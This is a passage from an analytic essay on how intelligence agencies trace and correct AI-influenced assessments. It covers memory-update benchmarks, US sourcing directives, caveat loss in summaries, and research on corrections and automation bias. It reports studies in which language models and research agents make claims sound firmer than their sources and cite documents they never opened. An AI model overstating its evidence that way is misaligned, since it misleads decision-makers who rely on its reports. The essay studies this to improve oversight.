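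The pattern varied by task. On two sets of logic problems, the models again did worst when the answer should have stayed the same, although they had made many mistakes before any withdrawal. On a task about tracking events over time, they did worse when the answer should have changed. The largest of the ten models had 32 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial systems, so the results may not apply to those systems. The results are still a good reason to test any model before trusting it to process a recall, especially a small one that an agency runs on its own computers.

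### Old entries in an agent's memory

Agents also keep memory entries that they should have retired. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which new information makes an old memory invalid without anyone pointing this out. In one, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg, so a good assistant should stop suggesting cycling routes.

For each change, the researchers asked the models directly whether the old fact still held, asked a question that wrongly assumed it did, and asked for practical help that depended on the new fact. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the existing models they tested, got 55.2% right overall. When a new statement concerned the same fact as the old one, such as where the user lived, it correctly answered 92% of the direct questions but only 30% of those with a false assumption. When the change affected the old fact only indirectly,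 as the broken leg did, the figures fell to 69% and 14%.

Questions that contain a false assumption are the most relevant to intelligence work. A planner is more likely to ask for the best approach to a naval building than to ask whether the navy still uses it. An AI agent may then plan the approach even if it has information that the building is now a school.

The memory system LightMem often failed to update old information even when it found a conflict. It usually retrieved the new information, doing so for 77.5% of the direct questions and the questions with a false assumption. When new information arrived, LightMem found the conflicting old entry 60.5% of the time, but it judged that only 3.3% of the entries it found needed updating, so both versions stayed in memory. Chao and colleagues also built a prototype that decides, as soon as new information arrives, whether to keep, retire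 or replace each affected entry. With the same underlying model, GPT-4o-mini, it scored 68.0%, against 8.7% for the model alone.

These scenarios are harder than a recall in one respect, because a recall notice states that a report is invalid. They are closer to the school in Minab, where an analyst had to infer that the building's use had changed. They also concern everyday life, and newer models have come out since the test.

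Wang and colleagues applied truth maintenance to agent memory more directly. Their system, PACMI, gives each memory a status. When new evidence replaces an entry, PACMI marks the old entry as superseded, marks the claim that rests on it as needing verification, and keeps a decision based on that claim as a historical record only. In the warehouse example, R would be superseded, B would need verification and C would become a historical record.

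In a test with 100 cases and 300 questions, PACMI made 3 errors and the best competing system made 29. Most of that gain seems to have come from a check for outdated assumptions in the user's question. When the researchers switched off the step that passes changes down the chain, errors rose from 3 to 11, a difference that could still be chance. Each case had only six memories, so the model had access to nearly all of them whether or not they carried the right status. Following the chain should matter more in a real agency, which would have millions of records, but cases this small cannot show whether it does.

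The results were clearer for questions about the past. PACMI, which kept the old text, answered all of them correctly, while a rival system that rewrote old memories in place answered only 42% correctly. An agency that overwrites its records could therefore correct its current intelligence but lose the information it needs to explain a past strike.

### What US rules require analysts to cite

Tracing which analysis depends on a report requires a record of sources. The main US rule on sourcing is Intelligence Community Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (2015). Analysts must add a numbered endnote whenever the text cites a source directly or a specific judgement depends on one. The endnote must name the originator and give an unambiguous identifier so that readers can find the source.

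The directive also tells analysts to cite "the most original source" that has the information in a usable form. This is a good defence against circular reporting, because an analyst who wanted to cite S would have to ask where S got its information and might discover R. But the rule works less well when an intermediate source introduced the mistake. If the analyst who reported on the Chinese ship had cited only the chatbot's source documents, a search for reports based on the chatbot's answer would have missed the analyst's report.

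A newer standard, ICS 206-01, partly closes that gap. ODNI revised it in December 2024, and Federal News Network reports that it covers citations of AI-generated reporting and generative AI systems. It treats an AI tool as a source. According to a guide by Pangea Research, analysts must give enough detail for a reader to judge the tool's contribution, because a different model version, prompt or setting can produce a different result. If a data provider is not the original source, the citation should also identify who created the data and what changes others made to it.

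That standard covers public and commercial information, but a chatbot may be summarising secret reports. A broader directive, ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires agencies to tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced data, with exceptions for security and operations, and to keep AI outputs traceable to their inputs "to the maximum extent practicable". Most of the directive does not apply to free public tools that staff use unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else, and these tools are the most likely source of unrecorded answers.

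Together these rules let a reader trace an assessment back to its sources. A recall requires the reverse, finding every assessment that used a particular source. Software can do this if the citations are machine-readable. ODNI's *Source Citations*, a specification for encoding endnotes, is meant partly to show collectors how often analysts use their material. Combined with the specification for machine-readable recall notices, it could produce a list of affected assessments almost immediately.

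The list would have gaps:

- **Products outside the rule:** Directive 206 covers the types of analytic product that agencies designate. A minister's speech or a cached chatbot summary would normally fall outside it.
- **Late or missing endnotes:** In a crisis an agency can issue a product without full sourcing and has up to 30 days to reissue it. The initial campaign against Iran lasted 38. Agencies also remove sourcing from versions for the public and may remove it from less classified copies.
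- **Short retention:** If a source is a chat session or a changing web page, the agency has to keep a record for at least a year. For products with a stated period of validity, it is that period or five years, whichever is shorter. The analyst's remark about the school in Minab was about seven years old when the missiles hit.
- **Unclear support:** An endnote shows that a judgement depends on a source, but it need not show whether another source would be enough without it.

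The rules are therefore a good start for formal reports, but they are not enough to trace everything that depends on a recalled report. An AI label alone would add little, because it does not show what the model read. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a bill that would require labels on AI outputs that inform lethal targeting and a review of how agencies label AI-generated intelligence. An existing law, available from GovInfo, calls for minimum guidelines on "tracking dependencies" when an agency retrains or retires a model. Such tracking would help an agency find the systems that rely on a faulty vision model, but not the individual assessments.

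### Whether software can do the tracing faster

Supporters of AI in intelligence can argue that software should make corrections easier. British officials took up to 16 days to trace the "45 minutes" reporting through earlier assessments. If every document had recorded its sources, a program could have found those assessments in seconds, and it could do the same across thousands of documents during a war. A chatbot can also log every passage it retrieves, which no human analyst does while reading.

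This reply is right about speed, but it depends on several conditions. The software has to record links as it writes a text, because inferring them later from the wording is unreliable. PACMI does not solve this problem, because the researchers supplied the links by hand. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing how performance changes when a model infers the links or when some are wrong.

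The links also have to extend across agencies, classification levels and allies. A program with access to only one agency's files will quickly produce an incomplete list. If R came from an ally and a second agency turned it into S, neither agency may be able to trace the whole chain, and the ally may have good reasons to hide its part.

The software then has to act on the recall, and retractions in science suggest that a flag alone may not be enough. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* took a random sample of retracted papers and found 397 in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. The catalogue flagged 392 as retracted, yet later papers cited 212 of the 397 at least a year after the retraction. Some may have cited the retracted work to criticize it, and their authors may never have looked at the catalogue. An agency can avoid the problem by preventing its chatbots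 from retrieving a recalled report as current evidence.

Reassessing the affected conclusions is harder than finding them. A program can determine that B has lost its only support, but someone still has to decide how much confidence A deserves when only S supports it. A language model could draft the new assessment, but the results from Park and colleagues suggest that a person should check it, particularly when it removes a warning.

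Fast recalls can also do harm when the recall itself is wrong. In a fully automatic system, a mistaken or politically motivated recall could remove hundreds of sound assessments within minutes, and an enemy who could forge one could easily deprive a command of intelligence. It is safer for the software to immediately mark assessments that rely on the recalled information as needing verification, tell their owners why, and keep the old versions so that someone can restore them.

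## How caveats are lost in summaries and briefings

When software marks an assessment as needing verification, that warning can still be dropped before the assessment reaches a commander or minister, who rarely reads the full text. Someone shortens it first, often more than once and increasingly with a language model, and caveats are the easiest part to cut.

The evidence comes partly from the Iraq papers of 2002, which people wrote and shortened, and partly from experiments in which language models rewrote scientific, medical and news texts. None of the experiments used classified reports, but they are still fairly relevant because "possibly" means much the same in a radiologist's report as in an intelligence analyst's.

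### How analysts express doubt

US agencies follow ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called ICD 203. It ties words for likelihood to numerical ranges and tells analysts to choose these words from one of two sets.

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
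| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

These words describe how likely an event is. A confidence level (high, moderate or low) describes how well supported that judgement is, which depends on factors including the amount and quality of the source material. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. To avoid confusion, ICD 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

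Analysts should also describe their sources, including how old the information is and whether the source may be biased or deceptive. They should tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies. If a major judgement has changed since the last product on the subject, they should explain the change. This is the closest the directive comes to requiring corrections.

ICD 203 also calls for "a clear main analytic message up front". That is sensible for busy readers, but the next person who shortens the text can copy that message and leave out the doubts further down the page.

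Caveats lose some of their meaning even when nobody cuts them. NIU (2024), a paper that the National Intelligence University completed in 2019, describes agencies that disagree about what justifies a given confidence level and analysts who seem to choose "moderate" by default. Senior readers had complained that the confidence statements were confusing.

### What a model's confidence score means

A vision model usually gives each detection a number that engineers call a confidence score. A score of 0.9 for a missile launcher is neither a 90% probability nor high confidence in the analyst's sense, though it looks like it could be either.

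The model calculates the score from how well the image fits patterns it learned in training. Engineers can calibrate the scores so that about 90% of the detections scored 0.9 in a test are correct, but this holds only where conditions resemble the test. Suppose that half the vehicles in the test were launchers and half were farm lorries. A score of 0.9 then means that a launcher is nine times as likely as a lorry to produce such an image. Now suppose the model searches a valley where only one vehicle in 100 is a launcher. The odds start at 1 to 99, and the image multiplies them by nine:

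$$\frac{1}{99} \times 9 = \frac{1}{11}$$

Odds of 1 to 11 are a probability of about 8%, but the screen still shows 0.9.

The score also leaves out most of what a confidence level or a source description covers. A model can score a seven-year-old image as highly as one taken this morning, and the score doesn't show whether an analyst looked at the same image and disagreed. A briefer who changes "confidence 0.9" to "high confidence" is therefore making a new claim, probably without noticing.

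Language models express doubt in words such as "I think" or "probably". *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites research showing that these words do not reliably follow the model's internal certainty, so a chatbot's "probably" may not mean a 55–80% chance.

### Conclusions that travel without their evidence

In their 1958 book *Organizations*, James March and Herbert Simon described "uncertainty absorption," in which someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence. The next person builds on that conclusion and does the same. People at the top then hold conclusions they cannot easily check, so they have to trust whoever drew them.

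Governments probably have to rely on summaries, because a minister who read all the raw reporting would have little time for anything else. But if the evidence later turns out to be wrong, people who never saw it cannot tell which of their conclusions depended on it.

Reasonable edits can remove caveats, as a hypothetical judgement about a factory shows. The analyst needs two sentences because ICD 203 doesn't allow a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence.

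| Stage | Text | What it has lost |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's report | "The plant probably makes drone engines. We have low confidence in this judgement, which rests on one untested source who last visited a year ago." | Nothing |
| Agency summary | "The plant probably makes drone engines (low confidence)." | The source warning |
| Briefing slide | "The plant probably makes drone engines." | The confidence level |
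| Target list | "Drone-engine plant" | The probability |

When a report says what a plant "probably" makes, there is a 20–45% chance that the plant makes something else, but the target list doesn't include that doubt. Putting the doubt in its own sentence helps people who read the full report, but it also makes the doubt easier for an editor to cut.

If the source then admits that he has never been to the plant, anyone with the analyst's report can see the problem at once. Someone with the agency summary knows that the judgement was weak but not that it depended on the source. The planner with the target list has no reason to connect a recall of the source's reporting with the plant.

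The format of a briefing can make the loss of caveats worse. The WMD Commission found in *Case Study* that the short articles in the President's Daily Brief left little room to express doubt, and that their headlines left none. Daily articles on one topic also seemed to confirm one another when they all came from the same source. A reader could not have detected this circular reporting from any single article.

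### Qualifiers that disappeared from the Iraq papers

In October 2002, US agencies completed their classified estimate of Iraq's weapons, and the CIA published a white paper on the same subject within days. The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two in July 2004. The Butler review, published the same month, compared the secret assessments of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee with the public dossier of September 2002.

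| Subject | Secret text | Public text |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's weapons programmes (US) | "We judge that Iraq has continued" them | "Iraq has continued" them |
| Chemical stockpile (US) | Probably at least 100 metric tons, though "we have little specific information" | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Drones (US) | Air Force intelligence disputes that their main purpose is chemical or biological attack | No mention of the dispute |
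| Aluminium tubes (US) | The Energy and State departments doubt that they are for a nuclear programme | "Some" specialists doubt it |
| Quality of the evidence (UK) | "Sporadic and patchy" in March; "limited" on 9 September | "Established beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons, in Tony Blair's foreword |

The words "we judge" marked a statement as an inference, so dropping them was more than a matter of house style, even though a public paper with no named author has no obvious "we". The Senate committee concluded that removing such caveats misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public. The estimate also gave only "moderate confidence" to its central nuclear judgement, whereas the white paper gave no confidence levels.

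The white paper also made one threat sound worse. Its key judgement on Iraq's ability to deliver biological agents mentioned possible attacks on the US homeland, but the matching judgement in the estimate did not.

Some qualifiers survived, but often in a less informative form. "Probably" stayed in the sentence on the chemical stockpile. The dispute over the tubes also stayed, but readers could not tell that the "some" who disagreed included the Energy Department, which had the government's own centrifuge experts. The British dossier acknowledged that intelligence "cannot tell us about everything", but this is true of all intelligence and told readers little about the evidence on Iraq.

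Butler found that warnings about the limited intelligence had been lost between the assessments and the dossier. The Iraq Inquiry went further in 2016, concluding that the intelligence had not established Blair's claim beyond doubt and that the Joint Intelligence Committee should have told him so.

Lack of space explains little of this, since the dossier's roughly 50 pages left plenty of room for a warning. The government had written it to make a public case. Restoring every missing phrase would not have made the US white paper accurate, because the secret estimate behind it also failed to convey how thin the evidence was, as the WMD Commission later found. Analysts believed the claim that Iraq could use some weapons within 45 minutes referred to battlefield munitions, but neither the committee's earlier assessment nor the dossier included that detail. British intelligence later withdrew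 the claim.

### What language models do to qualifiers

Many language models make claims sound firmer or broader when they summarize them. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) checked 4,900 summaries from ten models for three kinds of change: dropping a quantity, moving a past result into the present tense, and turning a finding into advice. Researchers had reported that a diabetes drug "was superior to placebo" over 26 weeks in a defined group of young patients. One model called it "an effective and safe treatment option". In an intelligence summary, all three changes together could turn "two launchers were at the site on Tuesday" into "launchers are at the site and should be struck".

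When summarising 100 medical abstracts, LLaMA 3.3 70B, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek produced broad conclusions 26 to 73 percentage points more often than the originals did, depending on the model and prompt. For the Claude models, the gap never exceeded 20 points. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared some of the models with experts who had summarised the same 100 full medical articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for the models. The measure is strict because it counts a change to the present tense as broadening, and such a change is sometimes harmless. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models gave unquantified scientific statements higher ratings than laypeople or experts did, which may explain the pattern.

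Newer models still change how certain a text sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from radiology reports, or rewrite them for the public. Another model then judged which version sounded more certain, and its judgments matched the consensus of human readers better than the average individual reader's did.

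The models changed the certainty of 38–64% of the scientific sentences when paraphrasing them, and of up to 75% when rewriting them as news. For radiology, the range was 13–38%. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Larger models were not consistently better at preserving certainty. Claude Opus 4.7 changed it in 56% of its news rewrites, compared with 75% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but GPT-5.4 did no better than its smallest version.

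The radiology sentences are probably a better guide to intelligence than the scientific ones, because radiology and intelligence reports both describe a particular case that the model has not seen before. That is mildly reassuring for a single rewrite, but errors in the radiology sentences built up with repetition. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five, whereas most of the change in the scientific sentences came in the first rewrite.

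Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tested much longer chains. They gave Gemini 3.0 Flash a 195-word news story about library repairs and asked it to pass on the important parts, then repeated the request 100 times, each time using only the previous version. They ran the whole chain 100 times. On average, about nine of the story's 26 details survived. The town's name always survived, but hedged phrases had a half-life of one step. Asking for a final version for a human reader restored almost none of the lost details. Most of the loss came early, so it could also affect real briefings, which go through far fewer than 100 rewrites.

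In another test, Ghafouri and Ferrara started with ten versions of a text about sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. The versions began between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness and all ended near 4.4, so tentative claims became firmer and strong claims weaker. For a commander, this could be as harmful as exaggeration, because a rumour and an almost certain warning of attack could arrive in the same moderately confident prose. A text with three distinct viewpoints kept, on average, fewer than one of them.

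Summaries may be especially likely to drop spoken doubts. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined shortened transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos and found that the shortening mainly removed conversational hedges. If meeting summaries have the same effect, an analyst's spoken "I'm not sure about this one" is more likely to be left out than a doubt that is formally recorded.

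AI research agents, which search for documents and write long reports with citations, can also overstate their evidence. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven of them. For each main claim, software gathered the evidence for and against it from the documents the agent had cited, and a model rated how far the claim went beyond that evidence. The ratings showed material overstatement in about a quarter of the claims from GPT Sol 5.6, about half of those from Claude Opus 5.5 and 85–93% of those from Gemini Deep Research. A human checker agreed with only 62% of these findings, so the true shares may well be lower.

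### Whether instructions help

Asking models for accuracy can backfire. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion were almost double those for a plain summary request. The gap between DeepSeek's summaries and the original abstracts grew from 26 to 67 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, as its gap shrank from 11 points to 4.

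More specific instructions worked better. Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original level of certainty. Together, these instructions reduced the share of altered sentences from 51% to 40% in scientific paraphrases and from 64% to 42% in news rewrites. The instruction about certainty removed most of the tendency to overstate it. But about four in ten sentences still changed, and although the errors were now about equally common in both directions, any one of them could still mislead someone relying on a single report.

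Changing a model's settings does not reliably preserve caveats. Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer broad conclusions at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model choose its most likely next word, but Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty at the same setting. The two studies measured different things and used different models, so an agency would have to test its own system.

The largest improvement came from combining instructions with full documents. Singha Roy and colleagues found that GPT Luna 5.6 had opened only 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. When they gave both models the full texts and told them to match their claims to the evidence, the share of materially overstated claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Neither step worked nearly as well alone. This matters to agencies because a model that sees only the briefing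 slide about the drone-engine plant cannot restore the source warning, whatever its instructions.

### What a "machine-generated" label tells the reader

NGA, the US mapping and imagery agency, attaches a different caveat, about who or what made the product. In 2025 its then director, Frank Whitworth, announced a standard label with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, a matrix on the label shows whether a machine interpreted the image or distributed the product. Software fills in these details. Whitworth wanted commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know what they were looking at so they could ask questions. NGA has not released the template or its full wording.

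The label is useful, but the public description doesn't show how often the model is right. A product from a model that almost never misidentifies a runway could carry the same label as one from a model that often mistakes lorries for launchers, and a reader who trusts both equally will misjudge at least one of them.

It is also unclear what happens when people and machines share the work. If an analyst accepts a detection with one click, the product no longer counts as untouched by people, even if nobody examined it closely. A label reserved for untouched products would not have appeared on the report about the Chinese ship, because an analyst had assembled the report from a chatbot's output. Readers could then take a missing label as evidence of careful human work.

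*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines what senior officials want to know. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation commissioned the study, which was carried out at the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, mostly analysts and officials. They then ran an exercise on election security in which 16 senior officials responded to invented results from a plausible AI classifier.

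The officials scrutinised these results much more closely than they normally would other intelligence. They trusted AI more to spot events than to explain their causes, and they wanted other sources to back it up. One participant said, "I know so little about AI, I just didn't feel confident enough" to decide. Knowing that AI was involved made this person hesitate but didn't help them judge whether it was right. Officials might be less cautious today, because they knew researchers were watching them during the exercise in January 2024, and AI has become much more familiar since then.

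Most participants thought a final product would usually need to say only that AI had played a part. Hughes and colleagues concluded that even this is sometimes unnecessary, because labeling every minor use would overload readers. They proposed that analysts reduce the technical measures to two, the model's accuracy and its past consistency, and combine those into one rating of "statistical confidence". That rating would help determine the probability and confidence terms in the assessment. Readers who wanted more could ask for a technical annex.

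The combined rating is uncertainty absorption by design, and it is probably better for most ministers than a page of error rates. Unlike a label about authorship, it gives them a judgement about reliability. But it doesn't show why a model is doubtful, so a minister who learns that the model performs badly in snow cannot tell whether "likely" already allowed for that. The minister could find out from the annex, but only if someone passed it on with the assessment.

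NGA's label for machine-generated products could be more useful for finding errors than for deciding how far to trust the products. If the agency learned that a model had been mistaking lorries for launchers, it could start by checking the labelled products. It would still have trouble finding summaries of them, because an editor who cuts "low confidence" to fit a slide will probably cut "machine-generated" too.

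## Why readers keep relying on a corrected assessment

A correction can appear in every summary and still not change what its reader thinks or does. People can remember a correction, accept it and still reason from the withdrawn claim. They can also trust a machine too much, or too little once they have seen it fail, and their organisation may give them good reasons to keep quiet about the machine's mistakes.

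Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which students and online volunteers read short invented stories or identified pictures of aircraft, though one experiment used officer cadets. None of the experiments tested how intelligence staff respond when an AI-written report is recalled, so they are a better guide to how a reader handles a correction than to how often a headquarters will ignore one.

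### Paint and gas in an empty closet

Psychologists call it the continued influence effect when people keep relying on a claim after it has been withdrawn. The standard test uses a story about a warehouse fire. Johnson and Seifert gave this story to University of Michigan students in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (1993). The US Office of Naval Research funded the work.

The students read a series of short messages from the fire investigation. An early message reported that a closet had held carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one reported that the closet had been empty. The students then answered questions that required some inference, such as what could have caused the explosions. Johnson and Seifert counted the answers that relied on paint, gas or careless storage. In one experiment, 81 students read four versions of the story.

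| Version of the story | Average number of answers relying on the paint and gas |
|---|---|
| Paint and gas in the closet, no correction | 4.32 |
| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" | 4.14 |
| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" and signs of arson | 2.60 |
| Empty closet from the start, signs of arson | 2.10 |

The plain correction made almost no difference, although 95% of the students who received it could recall it. Asking people what they believe may not reveal that they still rely on the original claim, either. In a companion experiment, only 13% of the students blamed the paint and gas when asked directly what caused the fire, but about 65% mentioned them as fact somewhere in their answers.

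Johnson and Seifert think readers kept relying on the false claim because it explained the events in the story. Without it, readers have no cause for the explosions and toxic fumes. In the companion experiment, some students read instead that a shop across the street sold paint and gas. Most of them remembered this, but they rarely used it to explain the fire. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, a review of such research, adds that a false claim can come to mind automatically without its correction. Both explanations may be right.

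In an invented version of the Chinese ship case, the commander also has reports that the ship has switched off its tracking signal and taken on armed guards. If the recall reads only "disregard the cargo report," a nuclear cargo is still her best explanation for both facts. Adding that the ship was crossing waters with a piracy problem would give her another explanation.

The originator should offer such an explanation only if it has supporting evidence, because an unsupported explanation may replace one false story with another. Even a good replacement does not remove the old claim completely. Students who read about the arson still mentioned the paint and gas directly almost as often as those who received the plain correction.

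Readers may more easily let go of a claim that explains nothing else. *Did he or didn't he?* describes an experiment in which people read that a fictitious student had slapped his girlfriend. When the researchers retracted the claim, readers fully revised their impression of him.

### How much influence remains

Later tests suggest that the effect is real but smaller than Johnson and Seifert's famous experiment (1994) implied. Researchers often express such effects as *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Johnson and Seifert's comparison of readers who had seen the false claim with those who had not gave a *d* of about 1.5. *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) repeated the test online with 44 French speakers and found a *d* of 0.69.

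The evidence that replacement explanations help is also unsettled. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2018) reports an online experiment in which 78 Americans read the warehouse story. A plain correction reduced their reliance on the paint and gas, and the data were inconclusive on whether adding the arson evidence helped further. Each message stayed on the screen for at least ten seconds, and Laurent and colleagues suggest that this may have made people read the correction more carefully. If so, slowing readers down is an easy remedy, but a commander facing an incoming missile would not have time for it.

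Several meta-analyses have pooled the results of many experiments to measure the effect more generally. *Debunking* (2017) combined results from 6,878 people. *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) compared invented claims with real ones. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) measured how much of the misinformation's influence remained after a correction. The last two reported correlations, which the table converts to *d*.

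| Meta-analysis | What it measured | Approximate *d* |
|---|---|---|
| *Debunking* | How far corrections reduced false beliefs | 1.1 to 1.3 |
| *Debunking* | How much false belief remained | 0.8 to 1.1 |
| Walter and Murphy | Reduction, for claims invented by researchers | 1.1 |
| Walter and Murphy | Reduction, for real-world claims | 0.3 |
| Walter and Tukachinsky | How much influence remained | 0.1 |

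Estimates of what remains after a correction differ roughly tenfold, so none can predict how well a particular recall will work. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, advises against quoting such averages because they combine very different studies. His example is a 2023 meta-analysis that concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science were, on average, unsuccessful. It averaged how far corrections moved people with how far they fell short, and the two nearly cancelled out. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) made the same objection in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*.

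Chan and Albarracín (2025), who conducted the 2023 analysis, wrote in their *Reply to* that article that they had wanted to know whether corrections eliminate a false belief, and had never suggested that corrections do nothing. They estimated the effect of a correction alone at 0.39. An agency deciding whether to send a recall needs the 0.39 figure, which favours sending one.

Intelligence may be harder to correct than most information. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well when the false claim came from a credible source, when people had met it several times, and when time had passed before the correction. A recalled report often meets all three conditions. *Debunking* found that false beliefs were also more persistent when people had thought up their own reasons for them, which is part of an analyst's job. But corrections worked better when they came from the source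 of the original claim, which is a good reason to have the originator sign the recall.

General warnings help little. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) found that a detailed advance explanation of how people keep relying on misinformation after it is corrected reduced the effect but did not remove it. A general reminder that not all facts get checked did even less. The permanent "AI can make mistakes" line under a chatbot's answers is closer to the general reminder.

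### Too much trust in the machine, and too little

Readers may also keep relying on a corrected assessment because they trust the machine that produced it. Automation bias, or trusting a machine more than its record justifies, can lead people to act on a wrong output, or to do nothing because the system raised no alarm. An officer may keep the machine's answer after an analyst has disputed it, and a planner who sees no recall flag on a record may assume that nobody has questioned it.

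Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people defer to AI advice in a military setting. They gave 9,000 adults from nine countries a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their own answers.

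Deference to the AI varied with how much people knew about the technology. Those with the least background in AI had about a 20% chance of switching their answer after its advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge producing overconfidence. But some of the advice was right, so switching often improved the answer, and these rates are a better measure of deference than of error.

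*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Among only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

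This is the best evidence here on military users, and it is fairly reassuring. The cadets also took testing into account, switching almost twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, while this made little difference to the civilians. People who respond to such information should pay attention when a model is recalled as unreliable on missile launchers. But the experiment cannot show that training caused the difference between the two groups, and the cadets were volunteers earning a small amount of course credit. They had no superior demanding targets and no assessment of their own to defend.

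Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in roughly 45% of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. That figure probably overstates their distrust. The cadets' figure is based on 516 trials, which is about the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who answered correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as having rejected the AI's advice.

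Better evidence of distrust, known as algorithm aversion, comes from experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2015. People who had watched an algorithm make forecasting errors became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a human. But Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people accepted more wrong advice from automation that was consistently accurate than from automation whose accuracy varied.

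The two findings are compatible. Users may trust a vision model that has been right for months over an analyst who disputes it, and then, after one notorious mistake, ignore a real launcher that it detects. A recall therefore has to limit both misplaced trust and misplaced distrust. "This model confuses farm lorries with launchers; its runway detections are unaffected" does that better than "this model has produced errors".

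### The airliner that was climbing

People can also hold on to a mistaken belief when a machine gives them correct data. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the plane climbing on a commercial route and sending a civilian transponder code, while crew members had reported that it was descending towards them.

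Kahn and colleagues present this as a case of algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected the answer. That overstates what the system did, because Aegis supplied the altitude and the code, but people had to work out what they meant. There is also little sign that the crew distrusted the system. They were in a gunfight and expected an attack, and investigators thought stress had led them to distort the data unconsciously.

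The display showed the correct altitude, but the captain received no message that it contradicted what his crew were saying. An alert reading "climbing, not descending" would have been a correction, unlike the altitude readout, though he might not have believed the alert.

Teaching crews to trust the screen would be unsafe. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missile batteries killed three people after their automated systems misidentified friendly aircraft. Those units habitually deferred to the automated settings.

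### Bad news for the boss

Sometimes people fully believe a correction and still do not report it to their superiors. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this reluctance the MUM effect, from keeping mum about undesirable messages. In organisations, the person who reports a mistake faces immediate embarrassment or a damaged career, while the benefit goes to people elsewhere who may never know what they avoided. Waiting for more certainty also sounds responsible. West Midlands Police kept denying that it had used AI after some of its staff knew that Copilot had been used, and CIA managers took months to recall Curveball's reporting.

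Correcting an assessment is riskiest when a leader has already taken a public position. After US forces struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, President Trump said the strikes had obliterated them. DIA assessed that they had not, and the press obtained its findings. In August, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the agency's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse.

The motive for the dismissal is not on record. The Pentagon gave no detailed public reason, and Hegseth removed two other senior officers at about the same time. Cohen reports, from unnamed sources, that the assessment outraged Hegseth and the White House and that they became upset with DIA's leadership once it was in the news. One source said DIA had begun the in-depth review without an express request from Central Command because it assumed such reviews were its usual job. The assessment may also have been too pessimistic.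 DIA called it preliminary and low-confidence, and the CIA's director soon said that other intelligence pointed to severe damage.

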